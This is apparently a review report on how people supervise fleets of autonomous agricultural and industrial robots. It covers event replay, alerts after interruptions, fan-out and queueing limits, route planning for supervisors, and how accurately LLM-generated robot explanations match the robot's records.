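Han and colleagues summarise an experiment in which 665 people tried to work out what had happened in three such cases. Combining physical movement, projected images and speech was the most effective method overall, but the best single method depended on the question. With projection alone, 60% of participants worked out the reason for the detour. With speech alone, participants quickly understood where the robot had put a part. Repeating the movement took longer but led to accurate answers about which object the robot had grasped. The results for trust and workload were inconclusive.

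Replaying a robot's past movements on a screen avoids the problems of having the robot physically repeat them, which would be impractical in many of these jobs. A meat-cutting robot should not move its knife again to explain a bad cut, and a sprayer can't drive back down the row without damaging more of the crop. The replayed driving also ended a few centimetres off, which Han and colleagues say could spoil a later step that depends on the robot's position.

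*User-Friendly Safety Monitoring System for Manufacturing Cobots* (Mun, Huang and colleagues, 2023) describes a screen-based system for factories where people work next to robot arms. A camera above the workspace tracks the person, and the software records their position and that of the robot's joints. An investigator can later replay the scene in three dimensions, change the playback speed and inspect the sensor data from any moment. The software also flags the periods when the person was inside the shared workspace.

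The researchers did not test whether the replay helps people diagnose failures, and it can show only what was recorded. Their system's flag depends on the position of the person's left wrist, so if somebody reached in with only their right hand, the replay could show a dangerous moment without a flag.

### Catching up after an interruption

Supervisors often look away to answer a call or deal with another machine. Smallman and St. John point out in *Improving Recovery from Multi-task Interruptions Using an Intelligent Change Awareness Tool* that most displays show only the current situation, so they do little to help people discover what changed while they were away. If the harvesting robot skipped two bunches during a phone call, the screen shows only a robot working normally when the supervisor looks back.

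St. John, Smallman and Manes, in *Recovery from Interruptions to a Dynamic Monitoring Task*, found that a written list of events helped people more than a high-speed video replay of the period they had missed. They argue that replay is appealing because it is familiar and realistic, but that realism is the wrong goal. Someone watching a replay still has to spot each change as it goes past, which is the task people found difficult in the first place, while someone reading a list can see the changes directly.

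People may not choose the better tool. In an earlier experiment, Smallman and St. John found that participants overestimated how well they would notice changes and underestimated how much automatic detection would help. A farmer who tries both tools for five minutes might therefore ask for the replay.

The University of Waterloo's *Interruption Recovery Aids for Mission Control Operations* describes a related design, an interactive timeline of past events for supervisors of teams doing time-critical work. The timeline is on a separate display to the side, so supervisors can look up what happened without covering their view of current events.

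These experiments did not involve farm or factory robots, but the problem is similar enough for the results to be useful. After a ten-minute absence, a vineyard supervisor might see a list like this:

- 10:42: skipped bunch 31, ripeness unclear, needs checking
- 10:45: box full, called support robot
- 10:49: still waiting

Each entry in the list could open a short replay of that moment. The list would show what had changed, and the replay would help the supervisor work out why, which is harder. The software should leave out the bunches that the robot cut normally, because at one every ten seconds they would make the entry about bunch 31 hard to find.

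### From a short simulation to a working day

The participants in Panfilov's experiment dealt with roughly a hundred faults in less than an hour of watching. A person supervising a reliable sprayer might not see a serious fault all day. Nunoo's trials lasted longer and had fewer faults, but eight faults in ten minutes is still far more than a farmer would tolerate. In both experiments, participants knew faults were coming and had nothing else to do.

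Some of the findings should still hold over a full shift. A nozzle icon that changes both colour and shape is easier to read than a small needle, and that is unlikely to change as the shift goes on. The general advice to let sensors find faults where they can should also hold, because people are probably even less likely to spot a slightly low boom on video six hours into a shift than in a two-minute trial.

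The exact figures are much less likely to carry over. Panfilov's participants learned to spend 70% of their time on the indicators because they found most of the faults there. If the indicators stayed green for a week, supervisors might look at the video more because it is more interesting, or stop looking at either screen. Nunoo's usability scores are first impressions after ten minutes, and Nunoo notes that fatigue and changes in trust could alter the results over longer periods. The recorded footage also played without delays or interruptions.

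Skilled operators might also get more out of the video than the participants in either study did, because they could recognise a problem from the look of the spray long before a gauge turns red. Only two of Panfilov's participants had operated a sprayer, and none of Nunoo's had. The five people with farming experience in Panfilov's experiment did no better than the rest, but the group was too small to show whether experience helps.

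Showing video only on demand is risky over a long day, because a supervisor who has come to trust the machine too much sees little reason to ask for it. The screen should therefore open the relevant video automatically at a few important moments, such as before the sprayer enters a new field or when a robot restarts after a fault.

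## How should robots call for attention, and how many can one person watch?

A robot should interrupt its supervisor only when the supervisor can usefully act on the problem now. How many robots one person can watch depends mainly on how long each robot works without help and how long it takes to help it. A simple formula gives an upper limit based on these two times. The realistic number is lower because several robots may need help at once, and the supervisor needs time to reach each one and work out what it was doing.

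### Supervision by exception

In supervision by exception, a person does other work until software alerts them. A farmer might mend a fence while five robots harvest grapes, and look at the screen only when their phone buzzes. This spares the farmer hours of uneventful watching, which people do badly, but it makes good alerts much more important. The farmer will miss problems if the software sends too few alerts, or so many that the farmer starts to ignore them.

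Wilkins, Lee and Berry (2003), in *Interactive Execution Monitoring of Agent Teams*, describe software that compares incoming reports with a plan and alerts a person when something threatens it. They built one version for army units with hundreds of soldiers and vehicles, and another for small teams of ground and air robots. They sort alerts into eight kinds. One of these, enemy activity, has no obvious use on a farm, but the other seven suit a vineyard well:

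- **Broken plan:** the harvesting robot is in the wrong row.
- **Broken standing rule:** the robot's battery has fallen below the permitted level.
- **New opportunity:** a row due next week is already ripe.
- **Predicted problem:** at its current pace, the robot will not finish before dark.
- **Backup plan triggered:** rain has started, and the plan says to stop picking.
- **Monitoring fault:** no data has arrived from the robot for a minute.
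- **Requested report:** the robot has finished row six.

### When is an alert worth the interruption?

Wilkins and colleagues distinguish the value of information from the value of an alert. Information is valuable if it helps the supervisor make a decision, but an alert is valuable only if that information justifies interrupting the supervisor now.

New information is usually worth an immediate alert, but not always. If the supervisor is freeing a jammed gripper when another robot reports that its box will be full in ten minutes, the alert can wait. A reminder can also be worth sending even though it contains nothing new. The supervisor may have heard this morning that a worker sprayed row seven yesterday, but if a robot is about to start picking there, it should still send a reminder because the supervisor may have forgotten.

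In an invented example, a stopped harvesting robot costs the farm €1 a minute, and a supervisor is three minutes from freeing one robot's gripper when a second robot stops. Holding back the second robot's alert until the repair is finished would cost €3. If an interruption would set the repair back by ten minutes, sending the alert immediately would cost €10, so the software should wait. If the second machine were a sprayer leaking €50 of chemical a minute, waiting would cost €150, so the software should send the alert immediately.

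Wilkins and colleagues' software uses rules, developed with experts, rather than precise calculations to place each alert in one of a few priority levels. They thought nobody could supply all the necessary probabilities and costs, and that exact figures from a poor model could give false confidence. An alert's level determines how the software presents it, for example as coloured text or a loud warning. When the supervisor is very busy, the software could show only top-level alerts.

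The software also keeps a history of its alerts as a rough guide to what the person already knows. By default, it waits 120 seconds before repeating the same type of alert about the same team member. After 12 minutes, it no longer holds back a new alert because of an old one, since the person may have forgotten the old one. It reports lateness or position errors only when a team member is at least 30 seconds late or 150 metres out of position, and if the problem keeps growing, it repeats the alert only at set steps.

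A farm would need different settings. A sprayer travelling at 12 km/h covers 400 metres in 120 seconds, so it should probably stop by itself if a serious fault continues. The software also counts every alert in its history as noticed. If the supervisor's phone was in the truck, the software would suppress the second alert because it had already sent the first, which nobody saw. Asking the supervisor to acknowledge urgent alerts would solve this.

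Experts judged fewer than 10% of the system's alerts to be unwanted. This is a good result, but it does not measure how many problems the software missed. A farm may find this rate harder to match, because false alarms tend to outnumber real ones when faults are rare.

### Sound or touch?

*Perception of bimodal warning cues during remote supervision of autonomous agricultural machines* (Ezeagba, Glazebrook and Mann, 2025) compared warnings that combined a visual signal with either sound or touch. The 25 participants supervised a simulated sprayer, both with tractor noise, as if in the field, and in quiet, as if near the field.

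In quiet, people responded faster to the warning with touch. In tractor noise, response times did not differ significantly, although noise might be expected to make touch more useful. The two warnings were also about equally noticeable, and participants preferred the one with touch.

With only 25 people, the experiment may have missed a modest difference between sound and touch in noise. The quiet setting is probably more relevant, because the designers Edet and Mann interviewed thought supervising from close to the field was the most workable option. Every warning also had a visual part, so the experiment does not show how well touch would work for a farmer who is looking elsewhere.

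### What should a spoken alert say?

*Examining Audio Communication Mechanisms for Supervising Fleets of Agricultural Robots* (Kamboj, Ji and Driggs-Campbell, 2022) tested supervision by exception more directly. Thirteen people supervised five simulated robots in crop rows while solving word-search puzzles. Each simulation lasted about eight minutes and contained 15 failures. When a robot failed, the participant said which robot to fix and then gave one of three commands, such as "reverse and retry".

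Each participant tried four versions in random order. In one, a tone identified the robot (a siren for red, a splash for blue), and one to three coin noises identified the fault. Another used short phrases such as "Error at red", and a third used full sentences. The fourth had no sound, so participants had to keep looking up at the screen.

| Type of prompt | "Easy to diagnose and fix errors" (out of 7) | "Overwhelming" (out of 7) | Puzzle words found per minute |
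|---|---|---|---|
| Short phrases | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.73 |
| Full sentences | 5.9 | 3.0 | 1.56 |
| Tones | 5.5 | 2.6 | 1.49 |
| No sound | 3.9 | 4.6 | 1.44 |

The ratings differed significantly between versions, and phrases were rated best, but the puzzle scores did not differ significantly. Kamboj and colleagues list improved productivity among their contributions, though the experiment shows only that people found the system easier to use with sound.

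Full sentences took a few seconds too long, so participants often answered before the sentence had finished. The system then failed to register the command, and they had to repeat it. Participants had to look up the meanings of the tones at first. Supervisors would presumably learn tones they hear every day, but might not learn one they hear twice a year. The participants all came from a university and the room was quiet, so a short phrase might work less well beside a tractor.

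### Can vibration show where a problem is?

A vibration can also show where a hazard is. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) gave 18 people a vest with 40 small vibrating motors. Participants monitored a simulated car or drone, and after about ten seconds up to three other vehicles converged on it. The position of each vibration showed the direction of a hazard. With the drone, vibrations on the chest or abdomen also showed whether the hazard was above or below.

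Participants did three trials with each vehicle, using the screens alone, the vest alone and both together. After each trial, they rated their own situation awareness on ten items. The total score adds the ratings for how well they understood the situation and how much attention they had available, then subtracts the ratings for how demanding the situation was.

| Vehicle | Screens only | Vest only | Both |
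|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 21.3 | 23.7 | 25.5 |
| Drone | 16.0 | 21.5 | 21.5 |

Both versions with the vest scored significantly higher than the screens alone, and workload did not change significantly. But people who could see nothing rated their awareness higher than people who could see the traffic. This might be because a few simple vibrations were easier to follow than four camera views. It might also show a weakness of self-ratings, which Wang and colleagues note relate more closely to confidence than to accurate knowledge.

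A sound announced the hazards in every version of the experiment, so the experiment does not test whether vibration would get a distracted person's attention. The results suggest that vibration could help once the supervisor is paying attention, for example by showing a farm worker which side a robot is approaching from. A supervisor in an office would gain less, since the direction of a distant robot rarely matters.

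### Signal lights on a meat-cutting robot

Lights suit a noisy plant where workers stay within sight of the robot. The meat-cutting robot built by Parekh and colleagues has lights that are green during normal operation and turn yellow when a hand comes near the robot's working area. They turn red in three situations:

- A hand enters the warning zone, and the robot pauses until it leaves.
- The force on the knife exceeds the limit, and the robot ends the cut.
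- The uncertainty score after a cut is too high, so a worker needs to inspect the meat.

The third trigger depends on a setting, β. The software calculates the uncertainty score as tanh(β × distance), which rises from 0 towards 1 the further the meat has moved. The larger β is, the less the meat has to move to turn the light red. For example, a shift of 10 pixels gives a score of 0.46 if β is 0.05 and 0.76 if β is 0.1. With a threshold of 0.7, the software would call a worker over only if β is 0.1.

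Using red for all three situations is simple, but a worker across the room cannot tell whether to do nothing, check the blade or inspect the meat. A different flashing pattern for "please inspect" would help workers distinguish a request for help from a warning to keep away.

Parekh and colleagues showed the robot to 20 experts in meat processing or robotics, who preferred the new system to standard alternatives such as a manual emergency button. The demonstration combined the lights with hand detection, the force-sensing knife and a planning screen, so it does not show how much the lights contributed.

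### How many robots can one person supervise?

Fan-out is the number of robots that one person can supervise at once. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, calculate it from two times. Neglect time is how long a robot works acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long each intervention takes. The share of the supervisor's time that one robot needs is therefore:

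interaction time ÷ (neglect time + interaction time)

If one robot needs a tenth of the supervisor's time, the supervisor can look after ten. Fan-out is therefore the inverse of this share:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Suppose each harvesting robot works for 20 minutes and then needs two minutes of help. Fan-out is 20 ÷ 2 + 1, or 11 robots. After helping the first robot, the supervisor has 20 minutes to help the other ten before the first needs help again.

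This schedule leaves the supervisor no time to mend a fence, answer the phone or take a break, so supervision by exception becomes impossible at 11 robots.

Measured values are often much lower. *Plan or not* (2014) reports a fan-out of 2.30 for a search-and-rescue robot that could plan and 1.66 for one that could not. By the formula, each robot took up about 43% of a person's time if it could plan and 60% if it could not. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood studied people who gave goals to simulated robots in a search task. According to *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014), the benefit of adding robots levelled off at about eight, and Olsen and Wood expected this number to depend heavily on the task.

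Measuring how long a robot runs before it calls for help can easily overestimate its neglect time. If a harvesting robot starts cutting unripe grapes after five minutes but does not call for help until 20 minutes have passed, its neglect time is five minutes. Fan-out is then 3.5, so one person can properly supervise only three such robots. Olsen and Goodrich found that people often stepped in before a robot detected a problem, such as when it was heading into a dead end. A complacent supervisor is less likely to step in early.

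A higher fan-out does not always mean more work gets done. Olsen and Goodrich point out that slowing a robot down can increase its neglect time. At half speed, the harvesting robot might run for 40 minutes between interventions, which would raise fan-out from 11 to 21, but 21 robots at half speed would pick no more grapes than 11 at full speed.

### What happens when calls arrive at random?

The formula is exact only if robots never need help at the same time. In practice, three might call within a minute and then none for 15 minutes. The table uses a standard queueing model in which the times vary randomly around the same averages, 20 minutes of work and two minutes of help. A robot in this model stands still until the supervisor has finished helping it.

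| Robots | Supervisor busy | Average wait before help starts | Robots working, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 44% | 0.9 minutes | 4.4 |
| 8 | 66% | 2.2 minutes | 6.6 |
| 11 | 84% | 4.3 minutes | 8.4 |
| 15 | 96% | 9.1 minutes | 9.6 |

With 11 robots, nearly four in five calls come while the supervisor is busy. Four more robots would do only about one robot's worth of extra work. However many robots the farm buys, no more than ten can be working at a time on average, because the supervisor must spend two minutes on a robot for every 20 minutes it works.

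*Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which people performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. A 70% cap would limit the supervisor in this example to eight robots.

Cummings and Mitchell also argue that robots wait for a second reason, which is that the supervisor has not noticed they need help. They add both kinds of waiting to the formula:

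fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If the supervisor in the example takes two minutes to notice each stopped robot, fan-out falls from 11 to 6. This adjustment is rough because when a robot waits for the supervisor to finish helping another one, the formula counts those minutes as both waiting and interaction. It may therefore understate how many robots a person can manage when most of the waiting is in a queue.

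To measure these delays, Cummings and Mitchell asked 12 people, mostly with military or pilot training, to supervise four simulated drones on bombing missions. Each person did two 30-minute sessions, one with seven events that required a change of plan and one with 13. The average delay was 82 seconds while the person dealt with a drone, 35 seconds while a drone queued, and 264 seconds while the person had not realised that a drone needed help.

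Including these waiting times reduced predicted capacity in the busier sessions by 36% to 67%, depending on how the software supported the operator. Capacity fell least with software that armed and fired by itself unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. Another version highlighted busy periods and suggested schedule changes. Its users became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they overlooked drones that needed attention.

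Only three people used each version, so the percentages are uncertain. But the long delays before people noticed a problem are a good reason to use clear alerts. In the vineyard, a robot that signals when it has stopped could save more time than one that restarts slightly faster.

Robots can also create routine work that nobody counts as a failure. *A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots* (2026) simulated robots that needed staff to load, receive and clean them. The staff time needed rose from about 29 minutes with one robot to nearly 100 with four, on the study's daily scale. With every fleet tested, more deliveries were late than when human staff worked alone, although the increase with two robots was only 0.37 percentage points. Harvesting robots need people to change batteries and wipe lenses, and this work should also count as interaction time.

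### Which robot should the supervisor help first?

When several robots are waiting, the supervisor has to choose. A call about immediate danger to a person obviously comes first. For the rest, Olsen and Goodrich describe three ways to choose:

- The software can present each robot in turn. This takes no thought, but an urgent case may have to wait.
- The supervisor can look at a summary of all the robots and pick one. This usually leads to a better choice but takes longer as the fleet grows.
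- The software can rank the robots by need. This is fast, but only as good as the ranking. If it ranks robots by lack of progress, it will keep sending the supervisor to one with a broken wheel, when it would be better to abandon that robot for the day.

If the supervisor can help every robot from the same place, they can decide which to help first using Smith's rule, a 1956 result in scheduling theory. For each robot, the supervisor divides the loss from each minute of delay by the minutes needed to help, then starts with the robot that has the highest result. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026), which studies software that asks people questions, notes that it is best to answer the most important question first if each takes equally long and the software has nothing else to do while it waits, which is a case of Smith's rule.

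For example, a stopped sprayer costs €6 a minute and takes six minutes to restart, while a stopped harvesting robot costs €3 a minute and takes one minute. Helping the sprayer first costs €36 for the sprayer and €21 for the robot, which is stopped for seven minutes, or €57 in total. Helping the robot first costs €3 for the robot and €42 for the sprayer, or €45 in total. The robot should go first, even though its stoppage costs less per minute, because restarting it delays the sprayer by only a minute.

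A robot may also be able to solve its own problem while it waits. A harvesting robot that cannot classify a bunch could photograph it from another angle or leave it for later. Its call would then lose priority or disappear.

### When the supervisor has to walk

The choice is harder if the supervisor has to reach each robot in person. A fallen plant can block a small robot between crop rows, and nobody can move the plant remotely. In *Increasing the Level of Autonomy for Agricultural Robots*, Driggs-Campbell, Chowdhary and colleagues (2022) ask whether the supervisor should go to the robot that called first, the closest one or the one that has made the least progress. They call this the traversing supervisor problem.

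Going to the closest stopped robot first can waste time. Suppose one robot has stopped four minutes' walk to the west, and three have stopped side by side five minutes to the east. Each takes two minutes to fix. If the supervisor goes west first, the four robots stand still for a total of 63 minutes. Going east first reduces the total to 49 minutes, and the supervisor finishes only one minute later.

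Ji, Dong and Driggs-Campbell (2022), in *Traversing Supervisor Problem*, give each stopped robot a reward, the extra distance it can expect to travel if somebody helps it. A route is worth the rewards collected along it minus the cost of the supervisor's walking time:

value of route = Σ e^(−λt) × reward − Σ e^(−λt) × μ × walking time

Here t is the time at which the supervisor reaches each point on the route. The factor e^(−λt) makes later rewards and penalties count for less, and μ is the weight given to the supervisor's time. When μ is small, it is worth visiting every stopped robot, but when μ is large, some may have to wait until the supervisor is nearby for another reason.

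Finding the best route is difficult because just six stopped robots can be visited in 720 orders, the working robots keep moving, and more may break down. Ji and colleagues therefore treat the current positions and rewards as fixed and calculate the best route for that moment. The supervisor heads for the first robot on that route, and the software recalculates at every time step. The software also favours robots with a long way to go, since the job ends only when the last one finishes.

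They tested this method on a simulated farm against four simpler rules. The table shows the average number of time steps needed to finish the job with the least reliable robots, so lower is better.

| Rule for choosing the next robot | 4 robots | 6 robots | 9 robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest reward after walking cost | 1,272 | 1,190 | 1,050 |
| Furthest from finishing | 1,097 | 1,010 | 987 |
| Gittins index (reward, discounted for distance) | 1,077 | 967 | 849 |
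| Closest | 1,060 | 929 | 858 |
| Planned route | 1,043 | 906 | 816 |

The planned route was fastest for every fleet size, but it beat the closest-robot rule by only 2–5%. A farmer without route-planning software would therefore lose little time by walking to the closest stopped robot, at least in fields like these. Always going for the highest reward took 22–31% longer than the planned route.

However, robots waited longer for help under the planned route than under the closest-robot rule, and the fleet was behind for the first half of the job. This could matter if rain is likely to stop work early.

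The supervisor in these tests almost never rested. With six of the least reliable robots and a planned route, the supervisor spent 893 of the 906 time steps away from the control centre. Better routes help an overworked supervisor finish sooner, but Ji and colleagues did not account for fatigue, and few people could walk a field all day at that pace.

### The time it takes to catch up

The basic formula treats interaction time as fixed, regardless of which robot calls or how many there are. Olsen and Goodrich divide an intervention into choosing a robot, understanding its situation, planning what it should do and giving the instruction. They expect the first two steps to take longer as the fleet grows. They think understanding each robot's situation is probably the main limit on fan-out, however capable the robots are.

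A supervisor with one harvesting robot probably remembers that it skipped bunch 31 and was waiting for an empty box. With 11 robots, they have to remember 11 sets of skipped bunches and full boxes, or look them up. Mixed fleets are harder still because the supervisor also has to switch between kinds of work, such as from restarting a harvesting robot to thinking about wind, nozzles and tank levels when a sprayer sends an alert.

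Even a small increase in catch-up time greatly reduces the number of robots one person can supervise. Suppose help takes two minutes with one robot, and every extra robot adds ten seconds to each intervention. With seven robots, an intervention takes three minutes, and the formula gives a limit of 7.7. With eight, it takes three minutes and ten seconds, and the limit falls to 7.3. The supervisor can therefore manage seven robots, not 11, even if the calls never overlap.

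The ten-second figure is invented, and there seems to be no good measurement to replace it. Cummings and Mitchell could record when a person selected a drone and sent a command, but not when the person understood the problem.

An alert can shorten the catch-up time by giving the reason for a stop and opening the robot's list of recent events. The software should also avoid switching the supervisor between robots unnecessarily. If a robot with a full box will need a new battery in five minutes, it may be best to deal with both in one visit.

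A farm can find its own limit without measuring catch-up time separately. Olsen and Goodrich suggest adding robots until the team's performance stops improving, though they warn that this takes many trials. A vineyard could add one robot at a time over a season and record the grapes picked, the ripe bunches missed and the time each robot spent waiting. It should stop before the supervisor is constantly busy, because a fleet that one person can barely manage on a normal morning will be too large when two robots break down at once.

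## Can a supervisor ask the robot in plain language and trust the answer?

A supervisor can usually trust a robot's answer about the present or the recent past to match the robot's own records. But the answer may leave things out, and the records may be wrong. Answers about the future and causes are less reliable, and people often fail to notice when a fluent answer is false.

Plain-language questions could help a supervisor understand a stopped robot's situation more quickly. Someone with eight harvesting robots could ask one of them "Why have you stopped, and what have you left undone?" without having to remember which screen shows the answer.

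### How the vineyard robot answers

In the system that Argenziano and colleagues built for the grape harvest, the farmer asks a question such as "What is your next action and why?" The software puts the question into a prompt with the robot's policy, the planning model and the stored facts about the vineyard. It sends the prompt to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model from 2024, and passes the reply to the farmer.

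The planner has already turned the farmer's instruction into a policy, so GPT-4o only has to describe a plan. The researchers divided the work this way because language models that make plans often hallucinate, stating false things as fluently as true ones. However, no other software checks the reply before the farmer hears it. GPT-4o also can't run on the robot, so a farmer in a row without reception would get no answer. The researchers expect offline models to be good enough soon.

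### How the researchers scored the answers

To score an answer, Argenziano and colleagues first had to turn its sentences into facts they could count. They gave this job to a second copy of GPT-4o, along with lists of the fluents and objects in the planning model. For example, it turns "I am currently in the initial location" into the fluent "robot-at loc0". The researchers then compared these fluents with the ones that were true in the plan at that moment, using two measures:

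soundness = true facts stated ÷ all facts stated

completeness = true facts stated ÷ all true facts

If f is the set of true facts and f̂ is the set of facts in the answer, soundness is |f̂ ∩ f| ÷ |f̂| and completeness is |f̂ ∩ f| ÷ |f|.

Suppose six facts are true when the farmer asks what the harvesting robot is doing:

- The robot is in row six.
- Its box is full.
- It has called the support robot.
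- The support robot is at the warehouse.
- The next bunch is ripe.
- Bunch 31 still needs checking.

The robot answers, "I'm in row six and my box is full. I've called the support robot, which is here in the row." Three of the four claims in this answer are correct, so its soundness is 0.75. Its completeness is 3/6, or 0.5.

A robot can get a perfect soundness score by saying very little. "I'm in row six" would score 1 for soundness but only 1/6 for completeness, so judging an answer requires both scores.

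For questions about the past or future, the researchers calculated both scores at every step of the plan and averaged them. Averaging can hide a serious mistake, because an answer that is perfectly sound about 24 steps and completely wrong about one still scores 0.96.

### How accurate were the answers?

The researchers ran 30 tests for each tense. In each test, the software picked one of six questions at random and asked it at an unpredictable point in the job.

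| Question | Soundness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| What are you doing now? | 0.99 | 0.67 |
| What did you do so far? | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| What are you going to do next? | 0.88 | 0.58 |

On average, about one in 100 stated facts about the present was wrong, compared with one in 25 about the past and one in eight about the future. Answers about the present left out a third of the true facts. Answers about the past were more complete, possibly because "What did you do so far?" prompts a longer reply.

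Accuracy also fell for moments further from the present, whether past or future. Argenziano and colleagues consider this reasonable because the plan can be long. But it is inconvenient for supervisors, who may well remember the last five minutes without asking the robot. A supervisor who takes over at noon needs to know about the whole morning, and the robot's answers are least accurate for the early part of it.

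### Are the answers really free of hallucination?

Argenziano and colleagues conclude that the robot's answers are "almost entirely free of hallucinations", especially about the present and past. Their scores support this for the present and past, but one in eight facts was wrong in answers about the future, which is too many to support the conclusion there. The test conditions were also easier than those in a real vineyard.

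Most importantly, the researchers checked the answers against the state of the plan rather than the vineyard itself. If the gripper drops a bunch and the software still records it as harvested, "I harvested bunch 12" counts as true. The system also doesn't track what people do, so if a farmer picks the last three bunches by hand, the robot's answer will leave this out. The researchers suggest that farmers could report their own work to the robot in ordinary language.

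They had also fixed the result of every uncertain event in advance, so the model made its mistakes about the future in a test where nothing unexpected could happen. But this method may have been unfair to some good answers. "I'll cut the next bunch if it's ripe" is the best possible forecast, but a list of plain facts can't include a condition.

GPT-4o might also extract the facts incorrectly, by interpreting a vague answer generously or repeating the first copy's misunderstanding. The researchers do not report comparing its work with that of human readers. In *Learning to Forget*, Bärmann, Plewnia and colleagues (2026) also used a language model to grade a robot's answers, but they tested it on 200 human-labelled answers and found 92% agreement. They expected it to do worse on recordings from a real robot, so they corrected all the grades for those recordings by hand.

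The seven expert farmers who tried the vineyard system used a simulator that carried out the plan action by action, and they could interrupt the robot at any time to question it. Argenziano and colleagues say the answers confirmed the earlier results, but they give no scores for this part and leave a proper user study for later.

The results show that a 2024 language model could describe a known plan accurately. Newer models would probably make fewer mistakes, but they would not correct errors in the record itself.

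### When is it dangerous to leave something out?

Argenziano and colleagues defend the lower completeness scores by arguing that a good answer leaves out minor details. This is fair, since a farmer who asks what the robot is doing does not want to hear the status of every bunch in the row.

But completeness counts all facts equally, so a score of 0.67 does not show whether the missing facts were important. If three facts were critical and the model left out facts at random, an answer about the present would include all three only 30% of the time (0.67³). The model presumably does better, but the researchers did not measure this.

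An omission is dangerous if the missing fact would change what the supervisor does and the supervisor assumes that nothing is wrong because the robot hasn't mentioned it. "I'm in row six and waiting for the support robot" is enough for a supervisor who wants to know whether the robot has broken down. But a supervisor who is about to send the robot to another field also needs to know that bunch 31 still needs checking, because nobody will check it once the robot leaves. Similarly, a sprayer that reports "I've treated rows one to eight" should mention a blocked nozzle, and a bolting robot that reports "bolt fitted" should add that the bolt has not yet reached the target torque.

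The safest solution is probably to have ordinary software report such facts, rather than letting the language model decide whether to mention them. Every answer could include a short list, taken directly from the log, of current faults, unfinished tasks and items that a person needs to check. Researchers could then measure completeness for this list alone, and any score below 1 would be a defect.

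### Can a robot remember a whole season?

The vineyard plan is short enough to fit into a prompt, but a robot that works for months collects far more history than a language model can process for each question. Its software has to summarise that history, search it or delete some of it.

Bärmann and colleagues tried all three with ARMAR-7, a humanoid robot that does household tasks. Its memory is a tree with single observations at the bottom, then events and goals, and broader summaries at the top. To answer a question, a language model starts at the top and opens the branches that look relevant. Entries expire after a set time, for example 15 minutes for a raw observation, unless a language model judges them worth keeping. A user who asks about something the robot has forgotten can tell it to remember such things in future.

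The researchers tested this memory on recordings from simulated households. They asked the system about an event after its details were due to expire, told it to remember such events, and later asked about a similar one. The table shows the share of fully correct answers for the longest histories. Tokens are the word fragments that language models process, so their number indicates how much processing an answer requires.

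| Type of memory | First question | Later question | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree that forgets and learns from feedback | 14% | 20% | 10,200 |
| Tree that keeps everything | 26% | 22% | 11,100 |
| Plain list that keeps everything | 70% | 72% | 37,000 |

The questions were designed to put the forgetful memory at a disadvantage, and it was the only version that clearly improved between the two questions on the recordings from the real robot. Even so, the plain list was much more accurate and cost less than four times as much per answer. A harvesting robot that handles a bunch every ten seconds makes only 3,600 entries in a ten-hour day, so a farm has little reason to delete any.

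Most of the system's mistakes happened because the model failed to find information that was still in memory, so a supervisor should not take "I have no record of a fault" as evidence that there was no fault. During several weeks of live use on ARMAR-7, the system's memory also ran 47 seconds behind events on average, and up to 7.2 minutes behind when a lot was happening, which is when a supervisor is especially likely to ask what just happened.

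Some robots also write summaries for their own use. *MEM* (2026) describes a robot that keeps a running note of what it has done, such as putting a plate in the cabinet. To produce training examples, the researchers asked a language model to keep information relevant to the rest of the robot's task and to remove or compress everything else. This helps the robot work quickly, but the note would make a poor record for a supervisor. For example, a harvesting robot could leave an unripe bunch out of its note because the bunch doesn't affect the rest of today's picking, even though somebody has to come back for it next week.

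### Can a language model explain why something happened?

A correct explanation can help people work out why a robot failed and how to fix the problem. In *Explainable AI for Robot Failures* (2021), 45 people without special training watched simulated robots fail at tasks in an office. Those given explanations that included the context and the robot's earlier actions identified both the fault and the solution significantly better than those given none. Explanations generated by software worked as well as ones written by hand.

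However, finding the right cause is harder than describing a plan. *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (2025) compares language models with a method that searches for causes using a model of how facts about the robot and its surroundings affect each other. The method changes one fact at a time and calculates whether the robot would have acted differently. For example, if a harvesting robot would have cut the next bunch had its box been empty, the full box explains why it called the support robot.

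In the main test, a simulated robot led a simulated person through a memory exercise. The researchers changed one of the person's traits, such as attention, so they knew the true cause when they asked why the robot then behaved differently. The search found that cause in all 196 cases where the robot's behaviour changed.

Two language models received descriptions of the behaviour tree and the causal model, along with the full record of events. When they were allowed only one reason, Phi-4 named the true cause in 6% of cases and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 did so in 45%. When they were allowed several, the figures rose to 20% and 53%. In 188 of its 190 usable single-reason explanations, Phi-4 referred to things that did not exist in the robot's software, such as "SequenceEffectiveness".

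The comparison gave the search an advantage over the language models. The search returned almost ten explanations per question on average, and sometimes as many as 37, and was counted as successful if the true cause was anywhere among them. It also used a causal model that matched the rules of the simulation, and nobody could write such an exact model for a vineyard. If the model contained no link between dust and blurred pictures, the search could never identify dust as the cause. Both language models were also small, and the researchers acknowledge that a series of models with separate tasks might do better. But small models are still relevant because a farm could run them on its own computer.

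Other researchers give language models different evidence. *ROS Help Desk* (2025) describes a system that uses a robot's log messages and sensor data, instead of its plan, to answer questions about faults. This lets it connect a failure with an unusual sensor reading, which a plan would not contain. Most earlier collections of failures came from simulations, so Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) collected 5,202 recordings of real robots handling objects and wrote 58,128 questions and answers about them for *Diagnose, Correct, and Learn from Manipulation Failures via Visual Symbols*. The model they trained on these helped a real robot recover from failures.

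### Letting the model choose the words but not the facts

A more cautious approach is to establish the facts with ordinary software and use the language model only to phrase them. *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models* (Olivares-Alarcos, Ahsan and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to a laboratory version of a factory job in which a person and a robot inspect the cases of computer drives. The software compares each run with earlier ones and explains how they differ.

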